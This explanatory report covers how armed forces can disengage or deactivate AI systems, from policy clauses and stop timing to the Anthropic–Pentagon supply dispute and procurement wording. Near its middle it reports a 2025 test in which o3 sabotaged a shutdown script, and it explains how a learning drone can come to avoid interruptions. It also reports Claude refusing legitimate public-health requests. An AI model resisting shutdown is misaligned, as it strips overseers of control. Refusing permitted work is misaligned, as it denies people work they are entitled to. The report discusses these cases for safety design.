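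Neither Britain nor Australia requires an off switch. The closest British wording is in the principle on responsibility, which calls for "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised". The MOD also requires staff to halt the deployment of a system safely if it is causing severe harm or is about to have significant negative effects. Staff can follow that rule by grounding a fleet of drones, but they can stop a drone already in the air only if it was designed to allow that.

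Australian Department of Defence policy requires the Accountable Officer to choose a suitable "control model", which describes how people control the system while it operates. The model could include an off switch, but the policy does not require one.

### The stopping clauses in Directive 3000.09

The most detailed rules, which apply only to weapons, are in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public version of Directive 3000.09. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing.

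Tan describes a case that would test this rule. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one. The drones could be well within their time limit and search area, but the formation the commander approved as a target no longer exists. A computer can check the time and its location much more easily than it can check what the commander intended. The cautious option is for the drones to request permission, which requires a working radio link.

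The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and "clear procedures" for activating and deactivating its functions. The clause on procedures predates the AI principles and was already in the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). Because the clause refers to functions, a designer can let the operator turn off target selection and leave navigation running. The directive does not list which functions operators must be able to turn off. The HALO Act, the Senate bill on AI in weapons, would require procedures for disabling all of them.

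For weapons that need senior review, officials check these two rules at different times. Before development, they verify that the weapon is designed to end an engagement or consult the operator when it reaches its limits on time or area. Before fielding, they verify the procedures for activating and deactivating functions. The checklist for the second review does not repeat the rule on time and area, but tests must still give enough confidence that the weapon will obey it.

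Only "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons must, by definition, let a person step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has failed. Other autonomous weapons can rely on built-in limits. Supervised defences against sudden attacks may skip the senior review, so the soundness of that exemption depends on whether the operator can stop the weapon in time.

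Engineers can check a stop function systematically by listing the weapon's operating states, such as transit, search, tracking and attack, and recording which state can lead to which in a table called a state transition matrix. Every state needs a route to a safe one. If a software update adds a state, testers must check that it has such a route too. The US Department of Defense notes that changes to this matrix may require new operational tests of the whole system.

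These clauses do not apply to mines, unarmed vehicles, cyber tools or software that is not part of a weapon. Michael Horowitz said that other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). An AI planning tool therefore has to meet the "governable" principle but not the directive's more precise rules.

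### Temporary and permanent stops

Suppose an armed drone starts tracking the wrong vehicle. If the operator disengages it, the drone keeps flying and can attack something else a minute later. The operator can also deactivate target selection until technicians find the fault, then switch it back on. In a one-time deactivation, the drone burns out a component or erases something it needs to run, and nobody in the field can restore it.

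Disengagement suits an isolated mistake. If the fault is in the model, the drone will probably repeat the mistake, so the operator needs to switch the function off. If the switch is reversible, an impatient commander may turn the function back on too early, and an enemy who captures the drone may be able to turn it on as well. One-time deactivation prevents both, but the force loses a working drone if the alarm was false.

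The defence texts do not specify which of these options to use. The American principle calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate", so disengagement alone would satisfy it. Directive 3000.09 pairs "activate" with "deactivate", which suggests that a system can be switched back on. The British and Australian policies cover AI until its disposal or decommissioning, but they do not require anyone to make a retired model impossible to run. A department could ask for one-time deactivation, but none of the four policies requires it.

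### Landmines as a precedent

International law requires permanent shut-off for one type of weapon, anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. Under Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, these mines need two mechanisms. The first is self-destruction, which must destroy at least 90% of activated mines within 30 days. The second is self-deactivation, in which an essential part such as a battery runs down irreversibly. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

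If a force scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and up to 10 may still work after 120 days. In that worst case, the backup has to disable 99% of the mines that failed to destroy themselves.

A battery is a good backup because the mine becomes safer when the battery fails. Every battery eventually runs down without a radio message, operator or sensor, whereas the self-destruct mechanism has to work at the right moment.

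The percentages are design standards that are hard to verify in a real minefield. A deactivated mine still contains explosive, so clearance teams have to treat it as dangerous. Britain and Australia, but not the United States, have gone further than these rules and joined the 1997 Ottawa Convention, whose members may not use anti-personnel mines.

American space launch rules require a rocket's flight termination system, which ends the flight if the rocket strays, to have a reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. By the earlier calculation, demonstrating that would take 2,995 flawless trials. Engineers can't destroy that many rockets, so they duplicate critical parts and test them separately. The "governable" principle sets no such figure for deactivation, so a switch that fails one time in ten would arguably satisfy it.

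### Permanent shut-off for software

Software is harder to shut off permanently because people can copy and reinstall it. If a drone burns out its processor, the AI model it ran still exists in other drones, on backup drives and on the supplier's servers.

An expiring key is the closest equivalent to the mine's battery. Engineers encrypt the model so that the drone needs a key to load it, and the key expires after, for example, 72 hours unless headquarters renews it. A captured drone then becomes useless without anyone reaching it by radio. But a model that is already running may continue until the next restart or key check, and the drone needs a clock that an enemy can't turn back. The shut-off is reversible while headquarters can issue a new key, and becomes permanent only when nobody has a copy of the key or an unencrypted copy of the model.

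Administrators can instead revoke the system's credentials, the digital passes that let it into other systems. A planning agent without valid credentials can't open files, task a sensor or send orders, even if it is still running. One administrator may be able to revoke credentials across a whole network within seconds, and a supplier that hosts the model can similarly cut off access to it. Revoking credentials does little to stop a weapon that carries everything it needs on board. The administrator can restore access by issuing new credentials.

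Erasing a model's weights comes closest to destroying it, but every copy has to be erased. Suppose a force has 100 copies, and each erasure has a 99% chance of success. If the failures are independent, the chance that no copy survives is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and on average one copy remains. Unlike a leftover mine, a leftover copy can be duplicated, so anyone who finds it can put the model back on 100 machines.

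A more physical method is to build a fuse into the chip. Once engineers blow it, the chip can no longer load a particular version of the software. As with the dead battery, nobody can undo this hardware change in the field. It affects only that chip, however, so a force that wants to retire a dangerous model for good would also have to erase the other copies and destroy the keys.

### How long a stop takes

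To stop a system, someone or something has to detect the fault and decide to act. The command then has to reach the system, and the system has to carry it out. Suppose these steps take 4, 5, 1 and 2 seconds:

4 + 5 + 1 + 2 = 12 seconds

A system that acts once every two seconds will take six more actions after its first wrong one before the operator stops it. The times are invented, but they show which steps are worth shortening. A perfect radio link would save one second, while an operator who already knows when to stop the system might save most of the five seconds spent deciding. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

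| Case | Detect | Decide | Transmit | Stop | Total | Further actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator watching one system | 4 s | 5 s | 1 s | 2 s | 12 s | 6 |
| Operator watching ten systems in turn | 28 s | 5 s | 1 s | 2 s | 36 s | 18 |
| Underwater vehicle 15 km away | 4 s | 5 s | 10 s | 2 s | 21 s | 10 |
| Automatic cut-off on board | 1 s | 0 s | 0 s | 2 s | 3 s | 1 |

In the second case, the operator looks at each system for six seconds before moving to the next. If a fault begins at a random moment, about 24 seconds pass on average before the operator looks at the right screen. In the third case, the delay comes from the signal's travel time. Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so the operator has to use sound, which travels through it at roughly 1,500 metres a second.

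The automatic cut-off is by far the fastest, but it will sometimes stop a healthy system. Suppose it checks for faults every second and gives a false alarm once in every 100,000 checks. A ten-hour mission has 36,000 checks, so the chance of at least one false stop is about 30%. To reduce this to 1%, engineers would need a monitor that gives a false alarm only about once in 3.6 million checks. As with runtime assurance, that is more realistic for a simple measurement than for a judgement about targets, so a person still has to watch for problems that simple measurements can't detect.

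Another solution is to limit the number of actions a system can take without approval. If a weapon needs the operator's permission to continue after every two engagements, it can't make six more mistakes while the operator is still deciding what to do. But the operator has to answer more requests and may start approving them without looking.

### Lost links and on-board timers

A stop command has no effect if it does not reach the system, so engineers often design the system to need a regular signal to continue. If the signal stops for longer than a set time, an on-board timer starts a safe response.

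Rules requiring weapons to deactivate are more than a century old. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. It also requires torpedoes to become harmless if they miss their target.

Designers have to choose how long the timer runs. With a 60-second timer, a faulty system that acts every two seconds can take 30 more actions after it loses contact. With a 10-second timer it can take only five, but it will also stop whenever a hill blocks the signal for more than 10 seconds. A sensible compromise is to use different timers for different functions. A drone might lose permission to fire after five seconds, continue on its route for two minutes, and then turn for home.

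The timer and the response also have to work. In August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its control link over Maryland. It was programmed to return to base if that happened, but because of a software fault it flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington. Operators regained control through another ground station.

Many newer weapons instead keep operating when they lose their radio link, because otherwise an enemy could defeat them by jamming it. Tan cites Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, in which each drone could adjust its path and carry out the strike after losing contact with its pilot. Russia's V2U, which can reportedly choose its own targets, can also operate where jamming prevents radio control.

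The American rules on lost communications links have become less specific. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that, if communications failed, they could not select and engage targets that no operator had chosen. The 2023 version drops this requirement. It still defines semi-autonomous weapons as engaging only targets an operator has chosen, and it still lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure.

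### What counts as a safe state

Engineers have to decide in advance what a system should do when it stops its task, because a moving vehicle or a busy headquarters can't just stop as a desktop program usually can. The MOD asks teams to consider whether a system should "fail safe", giving up its task and moving to a harmless condition, or "fail operational", continuing in a reduced form.

Cutting a drone's power in flight makes it crash. It can instead circle, return to base, land at a prepared site or hand control to a pilot, but each option has drawbacks. Circling uses up fuel, and the route home may pass over people or lead an enemy to the base. As a last resort, the drone might dive into an empty area that planners marked before the flight. None of these options stops a missile the drone has already released. The missile would need its own way to divert or destroy itself.

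A vessel that stops its engines at sea drifts. It may block a shipping lane, hit another ship or end up in enemy hands. Holding its position with its lights on and its weapons locked would be safer, as long as it has power and working navigation. A submarine drone can surface so that its owners can find it, but then the enemy can find it too.

In a command network, the danger is that people keep relying on a system that has stopped. A frozen map may look current for several minutes after the last update. Staff need a visible warning, a record of which orders went out, and another way to do the work. The MOD wants training to include cases where people have to go back to older ways of working.

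Stopping part of a network can also make things worse. This happened in August 2012 at Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose software contained no trained model. The firm had put new code on seven of its eight servers, and old code on the eighth sent out millions of unwanted orders. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then began sending unwanted orders too. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its staff could intervene but had no tested procedure for choosing what to switch off.

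### The 2007 accident at Lohatla

People debating autonomous weapons often cite an accident in South Africa, though its cause was probably mechanical. On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at the Lohatla training ground, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun fired towards neighbouring guns, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14.

The military's board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure that nobody had detected, in which a small spring pin had sheared, according to press reports of its findings in January 2008. Early press reports had suspected the gun's computer. In one account, an officer ran forward to shut it down but could not.

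The accident is therefore poor evidence that a computer chose to attack people, but better evidence about where to put a stop function. A command to the software may do nothing if the fault is in the machinery it controls. A physical block that keeps the barrels from turning towards people can work whether the fault is in the software or the machinery. So can a switch that cuts power to the firing mechanism, if someone reaches it in time. Guns of this type fire about 18 rounds a second, so a two-second delay means about 36 rounds.

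### Objections to off switches

An enemy may find a way to trigger the switch. In December 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone. An Iranian engineer told *The Christian Science Monitor* that Iranian forces had jammed the drone's link so that it went into autopilot, and had then sent it false satellite positions to make it land in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the Iranian account remains unproven. The method it describes would exploit the drone's safety response to a lost link in order to capture it.

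Engineers can make stop commands harder to forge by requiring a coded signature on each one, but the check might also block a genuine command. Suppose a drone has two independent stop channels, and each works 99% of the time. If either channel can stop the drone, a genuine stop succeeds 99.99% of the time, but an enemy has to break into only one channel. If the drone requires both, the enemy has to break into both, but a genuine stop succeeds only about 98% of the time. It makes sense to accept either channel for a stop that operators can easily reverse and require both for a permanent one. Signatures don't protect against jamming, because a jammer can start the lost-link timer without forging a command.

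Stopping a system can also lead to deaths. An air defence battery that shuts down during a missile attack no longer protects anyone, and a driverless truck that halts in an ambush leaves its convoy exposed. The US Department of Defense recognises this in its definition of failure, noting that minimising risk does not mean "never engaging targets".

The right moment to stop a system depends on the situation. Suppose a monitor reports a possible fault in an air defence system. If the fault is real and the system keeps running, it will kill five friendly personnel on average. If the crew switch it off during an attack, two people will die on average because nothing intercepts the missiles. Stopping therefore saves lives on average if the probability that the fault is real is above 2/5, or 40%. On a quiet night, when switching off would cause only 0.05 deaths on average, the threshold falls to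 1%. An automatic cut-off with one fixed threshold would be wrong in at least one of these situations. Commanders could set the threshold before each mission, or the crew could turn off automatic firing and continue by hand.

A third objection is that the operator may not notice in time, as happened with Patriot crews in 2003. A force can measure how fast operators use a manual switch by inserting faults into exercises without warning and timing each step. If the slowest tenth of operators need 30 seconds, designers should limit what the system can do in that time.

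A system that learns may learn to avoid being stopped. Suppose a patrol drone earns 10 points for taking a short route and 6 for a long one. Its operators interrupt half the patrols on the short route, and those patrols earn nothing. The short route then earns only 5 points on average, and the drone starts to take the long one, where nobody interrupts it. The interruptions have changed what the drone learned, though it has no wish to escape control.

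The Defense Innovation Board pointed to a remedy in a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt. Their method makes the learner value each situation by the best result it could have reached without the interruption. The short route then keeps its value of 10, and the drone gains nothing by avoiding it. But the Board warned that this is "no easy task" for systems that keep learning in service.

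The method corrects what a system learns from past interruptions. It doesn't cover a model that can read about its own shutdown and work out how to prevent it. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script that would have shut it down, even when it was told to allow the shutdown. Although these were laboratory tests with artificial tasks, engineers can take the inexpensive precaution of putting the switch outside the model's reach, in a separate circuit or an account that the model has no permission to change. Testers can then check whether the model can get at it.

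## Suppliers: usage limits and control over the model

The "Governable" principle requires that American forces be able to switch a system off, but it does not require that only they can do so. Armed forces get their language models from commercial companies, and a company may be able to stop its model, change it or restrict its use. A government can also order the company to do so. If a supplier withdraws the model, an air defence crew cannot choose a quiet night for the shutdown, as it could when switching off the system itself.

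### Where the model runs

The supplier's power depends mostly on whose computers hold the model's weights. If the model runs in the supplier's cloud, every request goes through the supplier's servers, so the supplier can block certain requests or close the account. It can also replace the model overnight, as Google did with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

When a model runs on a classified network, the supplier delivers a copy of the weights, and the force or one of its contractors installs it. The supplier can't see what users ask or change the copy unless it has kept a remote connection or built in a licence that expires. But any refusals the model learned in training remain in the copy, and the force still needs the supplier for new versions.

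The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. An armed force can retrain its copy to refuse fewer requests, and the developer can't recall it. But the force has to supply the chips and find and fix faults itself, and having the weights doesn't make the model predictable.

| Arrangement | Who can update the model | Who can limit its use | Who can disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
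| Supplier's cloud | The supplier, at any time unless the contract fixes the version | The supplier, through training, live filters and account rules | The supplier or the force |
| Classified network | The supplier trains new versions; the force decides whether to install them | The supplier, through training and the contract; the force, through its own filters | Whoever runs the servers |
| Open weights | The force | The developer, through the original training and the licence; the force can retrain the model | The force |

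A chain of companies often separates the developer from the force using its model. From late 2024, for example, Anthropic worked with Palantir to offer its Claude models to American intelligence and defence agencies on Amazon's cloud, according to *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026). Any of the three companies might be able to interrupt the service. Information also gets lost along the chain. Harper reports that the Pentagon acknowledges in its October 2026 contracting guidance that contractors closer to the original developer can generally provide more information about a model.

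### The "any lawful use" rule

The January 2026 strategy made model objectivity a procurement criterion. In the same document, the Secretary ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. A supplier that signs such a contract can't forbid a use that the law allows.

Under the rule, international humanitarian law still applies, and autonomous weapons still need any approval that Directive 3000.09 requires. But the Secretary can change the directive and the AI principles without Congress, whereas a contract limit stays until the supplier agrees to drop it. Removing supplier limits therefore gives the department's leaders more say over which uses are allowed.

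The rule also doesn't directly affect the model. A company could accept "any lawful use" and still deliver a model that refuses some lawful requests because of how the company trained it.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Most of the public evidence about these arrangements comes from two lawsuits between Anthropic and the department. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on 27 August 2026.

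American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the defence department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

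The second ban was stricter than American policy, since Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes what autonomous warfare could involve, such as Claude identifying a target by itself, deciding that the criteria for an attack are met and launching the weapon.

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked for a contract covering all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft wording for three months.

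On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. As an alternative, he threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

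The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense. Hegseth announced the designation an hour later and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. The formal determination is dated 3 March, and its reasons come from a four-page memorandum Michael had written the day before. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

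### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. In a court declaration of 17 March, he said it was "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation.

Anthropic replied that it had no technical means of doing this. According to its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company delivers the model to the department or a main contractor and then can't access, alter or shut down the copy. The model can't change by itself, and Anthropic can't see the department's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Even the two prohibited uses were limits set only by contract, and the company had no technical way to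 enforce them.

The government did not rebut this evidence. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael no longer mentioned a live shut-off and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern", and that Anthropic might instead secretly tamper with a future version before delivering it. On the evidence in the California case, Anthropic could not have switched off a copy of Claude Gov that the department had already installed.

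New versions are a more serious concern. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority opinion, which accepted that the department can't keep using models "trapped in amber". Each replacement is a newly trained model that may refuse different requests. The department and its cloud providers test every version before approving it, which should reveal any common refusals. But rare ones are hard to find, because a model that refuses one legitimate request in 1,000 will usually get through 299 trials without a refusal. A deliberate fault that appears only after an unusual trigger would be even harder to detect.

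In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The case shows that ordinary safety training can block legitimate government work without anyone intending sabotage. It is weaker evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic adapted for government users.

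Other suppliers' models carry these risks too. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and relied instead on its loss of trust in the company. It also argued that the risk of tampering existed regardless of what the contract allowed. If so, Anthropic could not have removed the risk by signing the "any lawful use" clause.

### The case for each side

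An operation can fail because a contractor is unsure whether the supplier's terms permit the next step, so the department's argument doesn't depend on a secret off switch. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. A commander facing a missile attack can't wait for a company to answer. Anthropic had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny, press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026.

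Another argument for government control is democratic, since voters can remove a government that misuses force but have no say in who runs Anthropic. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California decision gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a tool the military depends on.

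Anthropic's best argument about autonomous weapons is that Claude is not yet reliable enough for them, given how grave a mistake could be. Amodei made this argument to the department and said that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail. When a supplier tells the department that a use is beyond what its model can safely do, it provides the kind of information that the department's own "Reliable" principle depends on.

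On surveillance, Anthropic made a different argument. It argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. The company also pointed out that it had stated its limits openly and had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. It denied ever objecting to a particular military operation. One of its executives had questioned a use of Claude, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

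Tests could settle much of the disagreement about autonomous weapons, but not the one about surveillance. If Claude met an agreed failure rate for a defined use of weapons, Anthropic's objection that it is unreliable for that use would no longer hold. If Claude didn't meet it, the department would have its own reason not to use it that way. On surveillance, the government can reasonably argue that Congress, not a company, should fill any gap in the law, while Anthropic can argue that until Congress acts, no company has to sell a tool for a purpose it considers dangerous.

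Neither side disputed that the department could buy from another supplier. The lawsuits were about whether it could also declare Anthropic a security risk and make contractors stop using Claude.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth made two designations under separate statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. A difference in the statutes' wording proved important.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
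|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 25 September 2026 |

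In California, Lin read the first statute as aimed at covert acts such as hacking, not open disagreement over contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security only days before calling Anthropic a threat. Michael had prepared the factual basis one business day after Hegseth announced the result. That spring, the government was also discussing cooperation with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model.

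The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had refused in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

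In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that a company can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, so Anthropic's open practice of training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation. It also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's public views on regulation. That contradicts Lin's finding about the government's motive, although the majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower statute.

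Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the other verbs in the definition, such as "sabotage", show that "manipulate" means deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a security threat. This objection is serious because most commercial language models have some restrictions trained into them, and under the majority's reading there is no obvious way to distinguish Anthropic's restrictions from those of other suppliers.

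Hegseth and the department's spokesman welcomed the ruling as confirming their position. Anthropic disagreed with it and pointed to the California decision, which remained in effect (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported a rehearing (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). As of 20 November, the court had not ruled on the petition. Morse expects the court to grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed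 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The second designation stays in force in the meantime.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

A government can also cut off users' access to a model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare described the episode in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

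It is unclear whether any military user lost access during those 19 days. Copies of older models on the department's own networks should have kept working, because Anthropic could not shut them down. Users of a new model in the company's cloud would have been more likely to lose access. The National Security Agency, part of the defence department, had reportedly begun using Mythos in April, but it is unclear whether the June order interrupted its work.

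An "any lawful use" clause would not have helped a customer who lost access, because the order came from the government, not the supplier. Allied forces that rent American models face a greater risk from such orders, since export controls exist to restrict what American companies supply abroad. An ally can reduce this risk by keeping a copy of the model on its own servers, but it may still need permission to receive the next version.

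### Replaceable models

Wei and Shu propose that armed forces design systems that do not depend on any single model. A system passes their test if a mission can continue when one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification. They want buyers to treat this as a measure of performance, alongside accuracy and speed.

The principles list five ways a supplier can influence military decisions without formal authority, none of which requires bad intentions. It can build its policies into the model, change the model in an update, or threaten to withdraw it. It can also withhold information that the force would need to understand a refusal. Finally, it can gain influence gradually, as staff who use one model every day come to expect only what that model will do.

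In this design, the commercial model only does analysis. State-owned software chooses which model gets each task, converts every answer into a common format, applies the state's rules and records what happened. An authorised person must approve any consequential action. For example, if an analyst asks for a summary of vehicle movements and the first model refuses, the state's software logs the refusal and sends the request to a second model, and the analyst receives an answer in the usual format.

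The proposal is sensible but untested. The paper contains no experiment and omits the internal details of the design as trade secrets. A common format makes two models look alike but not equally reliable. The second model will make different mistakes, so testers have to qualify it for every task it might take over. If a headquarters uses a model for 20 tasks and wants 99% reliability at 95% confidence for each, testers need 5,980 trials in total without a failure. At 100 trials a day, that takes about two months.

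The backup supplier also needs to be in place before a crisis. Anthropic's top-secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, so a force that starts looking for a second supplier after losing the first may have to wait much longer than the tests alone would take.

Two suppliers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each is unavailable on 2% of days and the outages are independent, both will be unavailable on only 0.04% of days, or about one day in seven years. But a fault in a shared cloud, a single export-control order or similar usage policies at both companies could stop both models at once. An open-weight model on the force's own servers would be a more independent backup, even if it were less capable.

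Replacing Claude seems to have been possible but slow for the department. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers to choose from, but it gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. Outside defence, one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the California court that some of their members would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government.

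Making models replaceable shifts power from the supplier to the armed forces, as Wei and Shu intend. It would also make a supplier's warnings easier to ignore, since a force could send a task that one company considers unsafe to another company's model. Their safeguards against this are human approval and the state's own rules, so the design protects civilians only as well as those rules and approvers do.

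A force could find out how replaceable its models are by withdrawing the main one without notice during an exercise. Observers would record which tasks stopped, how long each took to resume, and how many more mistakes staff made with the backup.

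## Procurement: turning principles into requirements

The dispute with Anthropic was about what a customer may do with a model, but most contract terms for AI-enabled systems concern what the supplier has to deliver. Because the principles don't specify how well a system must perform, the buyer has to rewrite them as requirements with clear pass-or-fail criteria.

### From a principle to a requirement

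The buyer starts by listing what could go wrong in the defined use. For each risk worth controlling, the buyer writes a "shall" statement, which creates a binding duty in a contract, and attaches a measure, such as seconds or an error rate, and a threshold. The contract must also name the evidence the supplier has to produce, and give the buyer rights to the data, the logs and a retest after every change. Leaving out a step creates a loophole. For example, without named evidence, the supplier can choose the test that favours its product, and without a right to retest, the result applies only to the first version delivered.

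The US Navy paid for a detailed attempt at the early steps. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) of the Center for Naval Analyses collected 4,641 concerns about autonomous systems from almost 200 documents, including military targeting doctrine and papers by groups that want to ban autonomous weapons. They removed duplicates and anything that nobody could measure, test or act on, then worded the remaining 565 concerns as questions and sorted them into 13 groups, such as command and control.

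An engineer can easily turn many of these questions into "shall" statements. One is whether an operator can take over only the functions that use force while the system carries on with its other tasks. The requirement would be that the system shall allow this, and a tester could check it in an afternoon.

Other questions do not make good requirements. One is whether the system can analyse the military necessity of an attack, and rewording it with "shall" would not make it testable. Others require the buyer to make a choice. For example, separate questions cover whether a system can continue its task, circle, return to base or destroy itself if its operator loses control of it. A buyer who copied all four into a contract would pay for four responses without having decided which one the system should use.

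Stumborg and colleagues expected a programme manager to discard the questions on the list that don't apply and divide the rest into "threshold" requirements, which the system must meet, and "objective" requirements, which are desirable. If the supplier can't meet a threshold, the manager has to find more money, relax the requirement and accept the risk, or stop the programme. Any risk that remains passes to the commander who receives the system. This is a good reason to deal with risks in the contract, because a commander can restrict how troops use a drone but can't redesign it.

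### A worked example: deactivation

Suppose a force is buying an armed patrol drone that uses a trained model to pick out vehicles. The American "Governable" principle calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate it. The buyer identifies three risks: a stop command may take effect too late, a restart may turn the weapon back on, and the radio link may fail while the drone is tracking a target. The contract wording below is invented, including its figures.

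| Step | Illustrative contract wording |
|---|---|
| Defined use | These requirements apply to day and night patrols within 15 km of the control station, including patrols under radio jamming. |
| "Shall" statement | On an authorised operator's command, the system shall disable target selection and weapon release and remain in controlled flight. Both functions shall stay disabled, even after a restart, until an authorised operator enables them. |
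| Measure and threshold | While the link is working, the system shall disable both functions within 3 seconds of the command in at least 99% of cases. The link is working if the control station has received a signal from the aircraft within the past second. |
| Lost link | If the aircraft receives no signal for 5 seconds, it shall disable both functions without a command in at least 99% of cases. |
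| Evidence | The contractor shall complete 299 trials of each function without a failure, under a plan that the buyer approves, and supply time-stamped logs from the aircraft and the control station. |
| Rights | The buyer may keep and use all logs and repeat the trials on every new version, with the contractor's support at a price fixed in this contract. The contractor shall not install a version that has failed. |

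In the evidence row, "each function" means the commanded stop and the lost-link stop. By the earlier formula, 299 trials of each give 95% confidence in 99% reliability. At two minutes a trial, all 598 take about 20 hours for every new version. The buyer should fix the price of this testing before signing, because the supplier will have no competitor afterwards. Engineers could run many of the trials on the ground with the real radio and flight computer, provided they check in flight that the results match.

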